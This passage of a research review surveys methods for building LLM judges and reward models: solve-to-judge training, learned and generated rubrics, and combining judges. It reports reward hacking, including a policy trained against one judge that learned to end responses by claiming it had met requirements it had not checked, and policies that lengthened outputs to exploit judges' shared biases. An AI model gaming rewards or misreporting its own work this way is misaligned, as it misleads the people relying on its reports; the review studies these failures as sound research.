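For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap averaged 37% across three sets of math, science and general-knowledge questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so being able to solve a problem helped the model surprisingly little in judging answers to it.

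In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting the point gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the answer is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly when asked. But when it had to judge two responses, it praised the one that wrongly halved the 4 to get (2, 2), and faulted the correct one for using a point that didn't follow from the given steps. It had gone through each response's steps without working out the answer itself.

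S2J makes the judge solve the problem before judging, and rewards both parts. A correct verdict earns 0.5, and a correct solution earns another 0.5. For tasks with no correct solution, such as creative writing, a scalar reward model scores the judge's attempt and the two responses. The judge earns the second 0.5 if its attempt scores above the midpoint between the preferred response and the rejected one. If the scalar model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, S2J rewards only the verdict for that example.

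Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 pairs and compared three rewards.

| Reward | Solve-to-judge gap | Accuracy, checkable answers | Accuracy, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse, so the benefit doesn't come from extra practice at solving problems. The judge has to learn to connect its solution to its verdict. RM-R1 also solves reasoning problems before judging answers, but it is rewarded only for the verdict. The 7-billion-parameter version still had a gap of 31%, which suggests instructing a judge to solve the problem is less effective than rewarding it for doing so.

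S2J raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 66.9% to 72.7%. RM-R1, at the same size, reached 71.3% and used over three times as many pairs. S2J's gain was much smaller on human preferences than on checkable answers. When an expert judges research proposals, there is no correct solution to compare against, and the scalar model used instead applies its own standard rather than the expert's.

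### Learning the test instead of the task

A judge that scores well on a familiar kind of test may only have learned the format and preferences of its training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested JudgeLM, Prometheus and two similar judges on one another's test sets. On Prometheus's own test set, its scores correlated more closely with the reference scores than GPT-4's did (0.86 against 0.74). On JudgeLM's test set, Prometheus picked the right verdict in only 25% of cases when it compared two responses directly and 54% when it scored them separately, while GPT-4 did so in 84%.

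The judges also relied heavily on appearance. On four sets of pairs in which the worse response was more polished, they chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. When the researchers asked two of the judges to assess a specific quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, they performed about the same as with general instructions, so they lacked a main advantage of judges over scalar models. A small classifier that can't generate text came within about a point of JudgeLM on JudgeLM's own test. Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that SFT had turned the language models into classifiers for one task.

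Two 2026 papers repeat the objection. *JudgePanel* describes SFT judges as memorizing patterns, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* cites a finding that SFT helps a judge less in fields that demand more reasoning. The patterns in training data can be very crude. In about 30% of a popular Skywork preference dataset, Chen and colleagues found that every rejected response contained a stray formatting marker that the preferred one lacked. They removed those pairs before training RM-R1, since a judge could get them all right just by checking for the marker.

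Anugraha and colleagues trained their R3 judges on varied examples, which come from 45 sources, use three grading formats, and have differently worded rubrics. A later version of Prometheus still beat every R3 judge on the Prometheus test set, but it scored 55 on RM-Bench, where the smallest R3 judge scored 80. The RM-Bench result is encouraging, although R3 started from much newer models, and its training pool included data closely related to several of the tests.

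Reinforcement learning better answers the earlier criticism of SFT judges, and Huang led both pieces of work. After training on HelpSteer2 and the 707 Skywork pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Think-J agreed with human verdicts in 76% of cases on the test set for Auto-J, an older judge, compared with 60% before training. Auto-J's test measures the preferences of ordinary users, so the result shows that a judge can apply a common standard to new material. Whether it can do the same with an unusual expert's standard remains untested.

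New material also includes responses from better models. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard math problems, and tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell for every judge and training method. Judges retrained on the newer models' answers consistently did better on them, so the original judges were out of date, though part of the drop could also be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. All the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training.

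A fixed judge can go out of date in the same way within a single training run, and Ye and Benton address this with fresh expert grading. Singh and colleagues found that updating an existing judge with newer responses balanced performance on old and new responses better than training on either alone. They tested only SFT and DPO, so judges trained with GRPO may go out of date more slowly.

### The debt to the teacher

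A judge fine-tuned on few examples can still rely heavily on judgment from other models. R3 needed only 4,000 examples, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in all of them. Chen and colleagues' best judge used no new teacher reasoning because it started from a model already trained on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's output. S2J also relied on other models, although Sun and colleagues describe it as free of distillation from stronger ones. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on 26 million preference pairs provided its scalar scores for open-ended tasks, and a larger Qwen model helped write the responses in S2J's training pairs.

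R3's best 14-billion-parameter judge outscored its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on RM-Bench, 84.9 to 78.8. The whole lead came from math, where the student scored 92 and the teacher 66. On the other three subjects, the teacher's average was slightly higher. The student probably got its skill at math from its base model, Qwen3, and its standard for judging chat from the teacher.

Three of the projects trained a judge without the teacher's gradings, so we can estimate how much those gradings contributed. Reinforcement learning alone produced 12.0 of Think-J's 15.3-point gain with Llama-3-8B, 5.0 of RM-R1's 5.6 points (counting the changes to the prompt), and 2.6 of DeepSeek-GRM's 3.8. On benchmarks, then, labels alone can produce roughly 70% to 90% of the improvement. But benchmarks may understate the teacher's value. In an experiment on policy training, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable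 LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a reasoning judge was effective only if it had learned from the trusted judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

A developer without a stronger teacher can therefore rely on reinforcement learning, but would need many more labels.

| Judge | Base model | Examples with reasoning | Examples for reinforcement learning | RewardBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
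| R3 | Qwen3-14B | 3,949 | 0 | Not given; 89.3 |
| Think-J | Qwen2.5-32B | 707 | About 9,800, including the 707 | 86.5; 90.5 |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 8,700 | 64,000 | 85.8; 91.4 |
| S2J | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 20,000 | 79.1; 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | 186,000, plus 1.07 million general instructions | 237,000 | Not given; 86.0 |

All three projects with both stages used more examples for reinforcement learning than for SFT on gradings. Reinforcement learning also needs more hardware. *Beyond Correctness* ran SFT on one GPU and reinforcement learning on eight GPUs, each more powerful. But more labels don't guarantee a much better judge. RM-R1 used about seven times as many labels as Think-J on the same base model, and scored 0.9 points higher on RewardBench and 0.7 lower on RM-Bench.

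SFT is the only stage that these projects tested with fewer than 1,000 examples, but even Think-J's 707 examples were selected from 10,000 labeled pairs, and R3 kept 4,000 of 20,000 examples. An expert who has time for only 700 judgments can't label 10,000 pairs for the developer to filter. The developer could send the expert only the pairs on which the untrained judge's repeated verdicts disagree, but choosing uncertain cases has helped little so far. It would also miss the pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong, where an unusual expert's labels would probably help most.

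## Rubrics learned from a few comparisons

A developer with only a few dozen expert judgments can keep the judge's weights fixed and learn only its rubric, the written list of criteria it applies to each response. This takes fewer labels because there is less to learn. Choosing five criteria from a list of 1,000 takes about 43 bits of information, and 70 error-free comparisons provide up to 70 bits. If the labelers make mistakes as often as the InstructGPT contractors seem to have, the same 70 comparisons provide about 25 bits, enough to choose only two criteria.

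When a language model proposes the criteria for a rubric, it draws on reasons that people commonly give, which leaves out most absurd explanations. A scalar reward model trained on 20 pairs may learn that commas predict quality, but a language model asked to explain the same choices is unlikely to mention commas.

An expert can also read a rubric, delete any wrong criteria, and use the rest with a newer judge. But a judge with fixed weights can only apply criteria it can already interpret.

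### From 70 pairs to five headings

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method developed at Alibaba that learns a rubric without training any model. It has six steps:

1. Qwen3-32B reads one labeled pair and writes criteria that explain why the preferred response is better.
2. The model judges the pair again using those criteria. If it picks the preferred response, the criteria are ready for step 4.
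3. Otherwise the model revises them and tries again, up to ten times.
4. After every ten pairs, the developer pools the new criteria with those kept so far and selects a varied subset.
5. The process stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new. On HelpSteer3, this happened after seven batches, or 70 pairs, and left about 60 criteria.
6. A final step organizes these under five headings, each with a few specific checks.

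Step 4 uses a measure called the coding rate. Criteria with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and the coding rate is roughly the amount of information needed to record all the embeddings to within a fixed error. A set of near-duplicates needs little information, while a varied set needs more. For n criteria,

coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

where E is a matrix with one column for each criterion's embedding, I is the identity matrix, and ε is the permitted error, here 0.5. The determinant (det) grows with the volume that the embeddings span, so it is larger when they point in different directions.

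If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, but adding one with the same meaning as the first leaves it at 0.80. Repeating one of two unrelated criteria lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07. Because the rate can fall as the set becomes repetitive, the developer can use it to decide when to stop adding criteria.

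The coding rate does not depend on the labels, so a criterion that explains 40 of the 70 choices counts no more than one that explains a single choice, and a mistaken criterion can be selected because it is unlike the others. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a method for judging generated images, instead uses a form of logistic regression to select and weight the criteria that best predict the labels. With very few labels, though, some criteria would predict well by chance.

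Selecting criteria for variety still helped. With the resulting rubric, Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% on RewardBench 2 as the judge, compared with 79.1% when Xie and colleagues selected criteria at random. Using a flat list instead of headings lowered the score to 81.1%. Checking revised criteria against the label made little difference on RewardBench 2, where the score without the check was 82.0%, but it added 2.3 points on RM-Bench.

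The check is easy to pass because the model has already seen the answer. After the revisions, the criteria led to the right verdict on 96% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, but criteria can do that without reflecting the labeler's reasons. A language model can often write a convincing rubric for either side. *C2* (2026), which trains judges on both helpful and misleading rubrics, generated at least one of each for 93% to 98% of 5,000 ordinary preference pairs.

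### How much the 70 pairs contributed

With the learned rubric, the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in the data required. Their other results with the same model suggest a much smaller reduction.

| Qwen3-8B used as | Labeled pairs | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
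|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric | 0 | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Judge with example pairs in the prompt | 5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Judge with the hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 0 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Judge with the learned rubric | 70 | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Skywork scalar reward model | 26 million | 78.2 | 82.0 |

The judge had most of its ability before it was given a rubric. Without one, it nearly matched the Skywork model on the four-benchmark average, so the reasoning behind the 370,000-fold claim would also imply that the 26 million pairs were unnecessary. The rubric learned from 70 pairs raised the RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points. The Arena-Hard prompt, which people wrote for a chat benchmark, raised it by 4.6 points without using any pairs.

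The learned rubric seems better than the hand-written prompt overall. Its average across four benchmarks was 0.8 to 3.3 points higher with each of the six models that Xie and colleagues tried. But on RewardBench 2 alone, the hand-written prompt scored higher with two of the six. ICAI, an older method of extracting rules from preferences, came within 0.2 points of the learned rubric's average on Qwen3-8B.

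The comparison also depends on the choice of Skywork model. Another 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, built on Llama, scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2 and averaged 90.9% on the four benchmarks, well above the judge with the rubric. The judge also took a majority vote of ten verdicts on RewardBench 2, whereas a scalar model needs only one quick pass.

The five headings in the final rubric are factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, thorough coverage, and fidelity to the narrative and context. Most people could have written that list without seeing any of the pairs. The pairs probably mainly elicited standards the model had already learned, much as a few worked examples did in Mallen and Belrose's experiments.

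Two other results support this explanation. When Xie and colleagues repeated the process five times with different pairs, the RewardBench 2 score had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. They also learned a rubric from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, and it averaged 84.4%, compared with 84.6% for the rubric learned from human labels. The rubric has therefore probably captured a standard that people and GPT-4 share. Learning an unusual expert's standard would be a harder test. A developer could learn one rubric from that expert's pairs and another from the public's, then check which better predicts the expert's later choices.

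A rubric also can't make up for a weak judge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8% on RewardBench 2 with no rubric and 45.4% with one.

### Training a model to write rubrics

The Alibaba method uses the same rubric for every prompt, so its criteria must be general. A rubric written for a single prompt can be more specific, for example by requiring a packing list to include a raincoat, but it can also make the judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, 2026) report that GPT-4o was 13 points less accurate on JudgeBench with rubrics generated without special care than with no rubric. They blame missing, redundant and misaligned criteria, so they split broad criteria into finer ones and filter out the bad ones.

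Other developers train a model to write the rubrics. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes how OpenRubrics, an influential 2025 project, does this. A teacher model reads both responses and the label, then writes criteria that distinguish the better response from the worse one. A smaller model learns to write similar criteria from the prompt alone, and a judge uses them to compare responses. By Xie and colleagues' count, OpenRubrics trained on 35,700 pairs, about 500 times as many as the Alibaba method used.

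Two later methods change how the rubric writer learns. *CDRRM* (2026) contrasts the two responses before writing any criteria, to avoid the vague and overlapping ones that earlier methods produced. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge in turns, rewarding each verdict that matches the label. This teaches the writer which criteria help the judge and trains the judge on the kind of criteria it will receive.

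Criteria that come from comparing two responses can leave out what the responses have in common. If a user asks for a story with a happy ending and both stories end sadly, the contrast gives the teacher no reason to mention the ending. A policy that later writes a happy ending would get no credit for it.

Liu and Wang's own method, ReVeR, avoids this by writing the rubric before considering any response. The rubric writer works out what the user wants and how an answer could fail, then lists hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, and principles, which it meets to some degree. The judge scores each response separately and can run short Python programs to check rules about things like length and format. A response that meets more hard rules always beats one that does better on the principles.

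In one example, the user asked for a response containing the letter p at least 15 times, and ReVeR and Rubric-ARM generated the same rule for this requirement. ReVeR's judge ran a program that counted 16 p's in response A and 13 in response B, and it chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge, which could only read the responses, chose B every time and in some runs stated that only B met the rule.

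To train ReVeR, Liu and Wang had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write rubrics and grade responses without seeing the labels. They kept only the 30,310 of the 41,388 pairs on which its scores agreed with the label. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the response the labeler had rejected higher in about a fifth of all the pairs. If the expert has unusual views, discarding those pairs has the same drawback as Critic-RM's filter.

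Liu and Wang tested the judges on 11 sets of preference pairs, four of which measure how well a response follows instructions. The table shows averages of their published accuracy scores for those four sets and for the other seven. They also compared the rubrics with ones that experts had written from the same prompts, and the last two columns give the F1 score for agreement with the experts' criteria.

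| Judge | Four instruction tests | Seven other tests | Agreement with experts, chat | Agreement with experts, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 53.0 | 59.2 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenRubrics, 8B | 55.1 | 69.0 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 57.3 | 71.5 | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR, 4B, after SFT | 66.9 | 68.8 | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR, 4B, after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 69.2 | 27.0 | 38.1 |

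ReVeR averaged 69.1 over all 11 tests, ahead of Rubric-ARM at 66.3 and OpenRubrics at 63.9, even though it used models half the size. Its whole lead came from instruction following, where the right judgment often depends on counting words or checking a format. Rubric-ARM was more accurate on the other tests. ReVeR therefore looks most useful where an expert's requirements are explicit, and less useful for judging whether a research idea is promising.

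In the last row, Liu and Wang rewarded the rubric writer for rubrics that led the judge to the labeled verdict. The judge's accuracy rose slightly, but the rubrics became less like the experts'. The writer began to drop explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and to add general qualities such as accuracy. A requirement that both responses meet can't separate them, so including it doesn't help the writer earn a reward. A developer who tracks only accuracy on preference pairs would count the change as an improvement.

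Even before that change, ReVeR's rubrics matched only 47% of the experts' criteria for instruction-following prompts and 31% for chat. A model can infer some of an expert's criteria by thinking about the task, but apparently fewer than half.

Missing or unchecked requirements also matter when a judge is used to train a policy. Liu and Wang trained one policy with Rubric-ARM as the judge. After training, 56 of its 541 test responses ended with a claim to have met the requirements, compared with one before training. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but its average score for following explicit instructions fell from 77.0 to 73.8. The policies trained with ReVeR each made such claims at most twice and followed instructions better than before training.

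### Judges that prefer AI writing

Some rubrics make a judge worse even when every criterion sounds sensible. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from well-written computer-science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote a replacement of about the same length. When the same two models judged without a rubric, they preferred the AI-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they used rubrics generated for each paper, they scored the AI-written section higher every time.

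The instructions for generating those rubrics were to list the specific claims, methods and results that a good section should convey. A replacement that summarized the whole paper therefore scored well, while the original lost points for details that its authors had deliberately saved for other sections. The 100% figure is partly due to these instructions, and a rubric that required less coverage might have done less damage.

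Li and colleagues assumed that the original sections were better, but they had chosen the papers by asking an AI model to rate the writing, so nobody had confirmed this for each pair. *LitReview Arena* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a similar task. Experts who compared literature reviews ranked the human-written drafts first. An uncalibrated Qwen judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, a gap that means it would prefer GPT-5.2's draft in practically every comparison. A policy trained against such a judge would learn to write less like the people it is supposed to learn from.

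### Learning a rubric from finished work

Li and colleagues' remedy learns better instructions for writing rubrics:

1. The developer pairs each expert's section with a model's attempt at the same section, and treats the expert's as the better one.
2. A language model follows the current instructions to write a rubric for each paper, without seeing either section.
3. A judge scores both sections against the rubric.
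4. Another model reads the scores and the judge's reasons, starting with the worst failures, and rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favor.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 over seven rounds, using 32 sections from eight papers, and tested the rubrics on 20 sections from five other papers. At first, the original sections scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the AI-written ones on a 10-point scale. With the best instructions, they scored 2.8 points higher, mainly because the AI-written sections' scores fell. Under the new instructions, including details that belong in another section counts as a serious fault, and leaving them out counts as a sign of good judgment.

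This method takes none of the expert's time because it uses finished work in place of labels, so it is attractive for a developer whose expert has already published dozens of papers or reports. It works only if the expert's work is better than the model's, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the examples matters. The gap in favor of the human authors was 1.39 points for papers rated well written and only 0.37 for those rated poorly written.

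A rubric learned this way describes how the expert's work differs from one model's current work, so it can miss faults that the model develops later. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against their first set of rubrics, which raised its score on them from 8.1 to 11.0, where the human originals score 10. They then learned a second set from the trained model's faults. On that set, the model scored 10.4 before the training and 7.0 after it. After training on both sets, the model scored 9.6 on a third set that it hadn't trained on, compared with 8.4 for the original model. Claude 5.5 Opus, with no such training, also scored 9.6.

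In blind comparisons, the researchers also preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and in 19 of 20 story continuations. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, said they had "solved the AI slop problem", and points out that the evidence was these 38 judgments.

Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck. But the comparison was with the untrained model, so it doesn't show that the new writing was as good as an expert's. It also doesn't show how much the learned rubrics contributed, because Li and colleagues didn't have people compare this model with one trained on ordinary rubrics. The researchers may also have recognized the style they had trained for, even though they didn't know which model had written each text.

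The rubrics also missed some obvious changes. Training on stories raised the model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human originals averaged 17. Li and colleagues brought the model's average down to 20, without changing the rubric score, by adding a reward from a short program that compared features such as sentence length with those of the original. As with ReVeR's word counts, a program was more reliable than a judge for something that can be measured exactly.

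The method worked much less well for Wikipedia articles, where training raised the score from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge that provided the rewards. In a separate test, they gave the same learned rubrics to several judges. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones, while the stronger judges scored the human writing higher.

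## Combining several criteria, rubrics and judges

A rubric splits one judgment into several, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response. A developer therefore has to decide how to combine the verdicts on separate criteria, and sometimes the scores from several rubrics or judges.

### Adding up points or rating the whole response

The simplest method is a weighted sum. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

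reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has three criteria: the response should name the likely cause (weight 5), say when to see a doctor (3) and avoid jargon (1). A response that meets only the first and last criteria earns (5 + 1) / 9 = 0.67. The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the response a single rating, such as 7 out of 10, which removes the need to choose exact weights.

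*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer and labeled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are the trained policies' scores on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physicians' grading criteria.

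| How the judge set the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating, no rubric | 0.249 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.298 |
| One rating based on the whole rubric | 0.319 |
| One rating based on the reference answer | 0.316 |

The whole rubric beat the plain rating by 0.07, but showing the judge the reference answer worked almost as well. Much of the gain may come from the reference answer rather than the list of criteria.

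Another experiment, with 3,500 different HealthBench prompts for training, separates the two better. Policies trained with the plain rating scored 0.239, those trained with rubrics written without the reference answer scored 0.320, and those trained with rubrics written with it scored 0.359. Training with physicians' own rubrics gave 0.348, so an expert who has already written good answers may not need to write rubrics too. But HealthBench grades with rubrics, which probably favors policies trained on them. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, the best rubric method beat the plain rating by only 7% in relative terms.

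A weighted sum can hide a serious fault. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. With four essential criteria, three important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, a response that fails only the pitfall criterion because it contains dangerous misinformation still scores 6.7 / 7.6 = 0.88. A judge that rates the whole response can give it a 2 out of 10. To address this problem, Liu and Wang's ReVeR always ranks a response that meets more hard rules above one that meets fewer. Adjusting the weights may not help much, since removing them made little difference to the trained policy.

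### Fitting the combination to human ratings

A developer with a small set of expert ratings can also learn how to combine the criteria. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses nine questions to evaluate conversations in which an AI system helped people find information, on criteria such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. A language model gives a probability for every possible answer to each question, and a small neural network uses these probabilities to predict how a particular person would rate the conversation.

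The network has much less to learn than a scalar reward model because, if each question had four possible answers, its input would be 36 numbers instead of a whole conversation. Some of its parameters are shared by all raters, and others are specific to each rater. The shared parameters might capture that bad citations annoy nearly everyone, while one expert's own parameters might capture that they annoy that expert more than most.

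The network predicted people's overall satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 4, with a root-mean-square error below 0.5. This was about half the error without calibration. The method seems well suited to an expert with unusual views, because it can learn that the expert dislikes something the language model would normally reward. But it can't learn about a quality that none of the questions covers.

### Putting different prompts on one scale

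Scores from different prompts are often impossible to compare. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a response that scores 2.0 against weak alternatives may be worse than one that scores 0.5 against strong ones. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, solve this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses shared questions to place people on one scale. They worked on search engines, so their judge compares documents found for a query, not a model's responses to a prompt. Their method has three steps:

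1. The judge scores the documents for one query in groups of ten, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these scores into a detailed ranking.
2. The judge checks every document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, which range from easy to hard.
3. A statistical fit finds a stretch and a shift for each query, so that the adjusted scores best predict the judge's answers in step 2.

The fit uses two equations:

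quality = stretch × Bradley-Terry score + shift

P(document meets criterion) = sigmoid(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

A criterion's difficulty is the quality at which a document has a 50% chance of meeting it, and its discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with quality. Both are the same for every query, which links the queries. The table shows the fitted difficulties and the chance that a document of quality 0.71 meets each criterion.

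| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Its topic relates to the query | −2.57 | 98% |
| It contains specific, useful information | −2.00 | 95% |
| It discusses the particular thing asked about | −0.25 | 71% |
| It answers the question directly | 0.71 | 50% |
| It treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 9% |

The criteria alone are too coarse to separate similar documents, and the Bradley-Terry scores alone can't be compared between queries. Step 3 keeps the ranking within each query and changes only how documents from different queries compare.

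To test the result, Schmidt and colleagues collected 7,080 grades from 46 people who couldn't see the judge's scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The fit used no human grades. However, the annotators answered questions designed to resemble the five criteria, which probably inflated the agreement.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the calibrated score as a reward for training language models, but they haven't tested this. GRPO would probably benefit less than other methods, because it already cancels the shift by subtracting the group's average and the stretch by dividing by the group's spread. A common scale would be more useful for setting a pass mark or choosing prompts that the policy handles badly.

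*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same kind of model to the criteria in a training rubric and treats each verdict as evidence about a response's underlying quality. When the curve is a sigmoid, the method reduces to ranking responses by a weighted sum. The best estimate of quality rises with the total discrimination of the criteria a response meets, and the criteria's difficulties don't affect the ranking.

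In the medical example, suppose the criteria had discriminations of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. A response that met the last two would total 3.0 and outrank one that met the first and last, which would total 2.0, although the original weights ranked them the other way round. Weighting by discrimination gives more influence to criteria that track overall quality, but could give too little to a rare, vital safety check. The model also assumes that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion, which may not hold when criteria conflict, as brevity and thoroughness often do.

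### Rubrics written from several points of view

A rubric can only reward what its author thought to include. Fu, Yang and colleagues give an example in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), where a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. An ordinary generated rubric gave the most weight to covering every company. A better rubric rewarded calling the request impractical and proposing a narrower scope.

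A language model writes the better rubric in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, it writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is the weighted sum over the combined list.

When GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, it picked the right response in 74.5% of RewardBench 2 questions with the five-role rubrics, compared with 64.4% with the best alternative. Fu and colleagues also trained a small policy on 2,000 prompts. Using five roles instead of one improved its score by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench, a test of varied open-ended tasks, and by 3.4 points on a hard subset of HealthBench.

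Part of the gain in accuracy may simply come from having more criteria. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rubrics from a single role chose the right response in at most 35% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because short rubrics left many pairs tied. Five roles produce 15 to 35 criteria, so ties are less common.

Fu and colleagues remove only criteria with identical wording, because they regard agreement between roles as a sign that a criterion matters. But the same language model plays all five roles, so the agreement may just reflect that model's preferences. If three roles each contribute a differently worded clarity criterion with a weight of 2, and one contributes an accuracy criterion with a weight of 3, clarity counts twice as much as accuracy.

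### Why averaging leaves shared errors

Even when the judges are different models, their mistakes overlap. Suppose nine judges score a story, each with a random error of about 6 points, and all nine overrate long stories by 10 points. If the random errors are independent, averaging reduces them to about 2 points (6 / √9), but the 10-point error remains. GRPO doesn't cancel this error either, because it raises the scores of long stories more than those of short ones.

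Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

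where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Human labelers also disagreed on many of the items, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on pairs from RewardBench, where the task is closer to how developers use judges in training.

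Established methods for giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when they had access to the correct answers. *CARE* (2026) instead models each score as a mixture of true quality and other influences that affect several judges at once. According to Kohli, this reduces the error in combined scores by up to 25%. A bias that every judge shares would be the hardest to separate from quality, but a few dozen expert scores might help to expose it.

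### Using confidence and disagreement

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of judges in policy training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, changing only the judge. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 across five judges, compared with 0.257 before training. Two of these judges had produced scores of 0.296 and 0.338 on their own, and training on the average of their ratings gave 0.307, so using the stronger judge alone would have been better.

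Their method, RaRE, uses two further pieces of information. The first is each judge's confidence, based on the probabilities it gives to the ratings 1 to 5:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, with a variance of 0.09 and a confidence of 0.92. Another judge is evenly split between a 2 and a 4, so its expected rating is 3.0 and its confidence is 0.50. The plain average of the two expected ratings is 3.55, while the confidence-weighted average is 3.71.

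The second is disagreement between the two ratings. If they differ by more than 1.2 points, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average for its group, so the response doesn't contribute to training. In the example above, the gap is 1.1, so the response is still used.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, confidence weighting alone scored 0.330, slightly below either judge by itself. Adding the disagreement rule raised the score to 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

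The size of that gain is uncertain. In a test with another pair of judges, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Dropping so few responses shouldn't lower the score that much, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the variation. On GPQA Diamond, where Liu, Harrington and colleagues repeated each training run five times, RaRE's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

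Disagreement also can't reveal a bias that both judges share. The policy's responses averaged 1,610 characters before training, and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training against any one of four judges. The disagreement rule can also discard useful warnings, because one judge may have detected a danger that the other missed. A developer with access to an expert could send these disputed responses to the expert instead of ignoring them. Ye and Benton combine the grading prompts whose scores agree best with the expert's.

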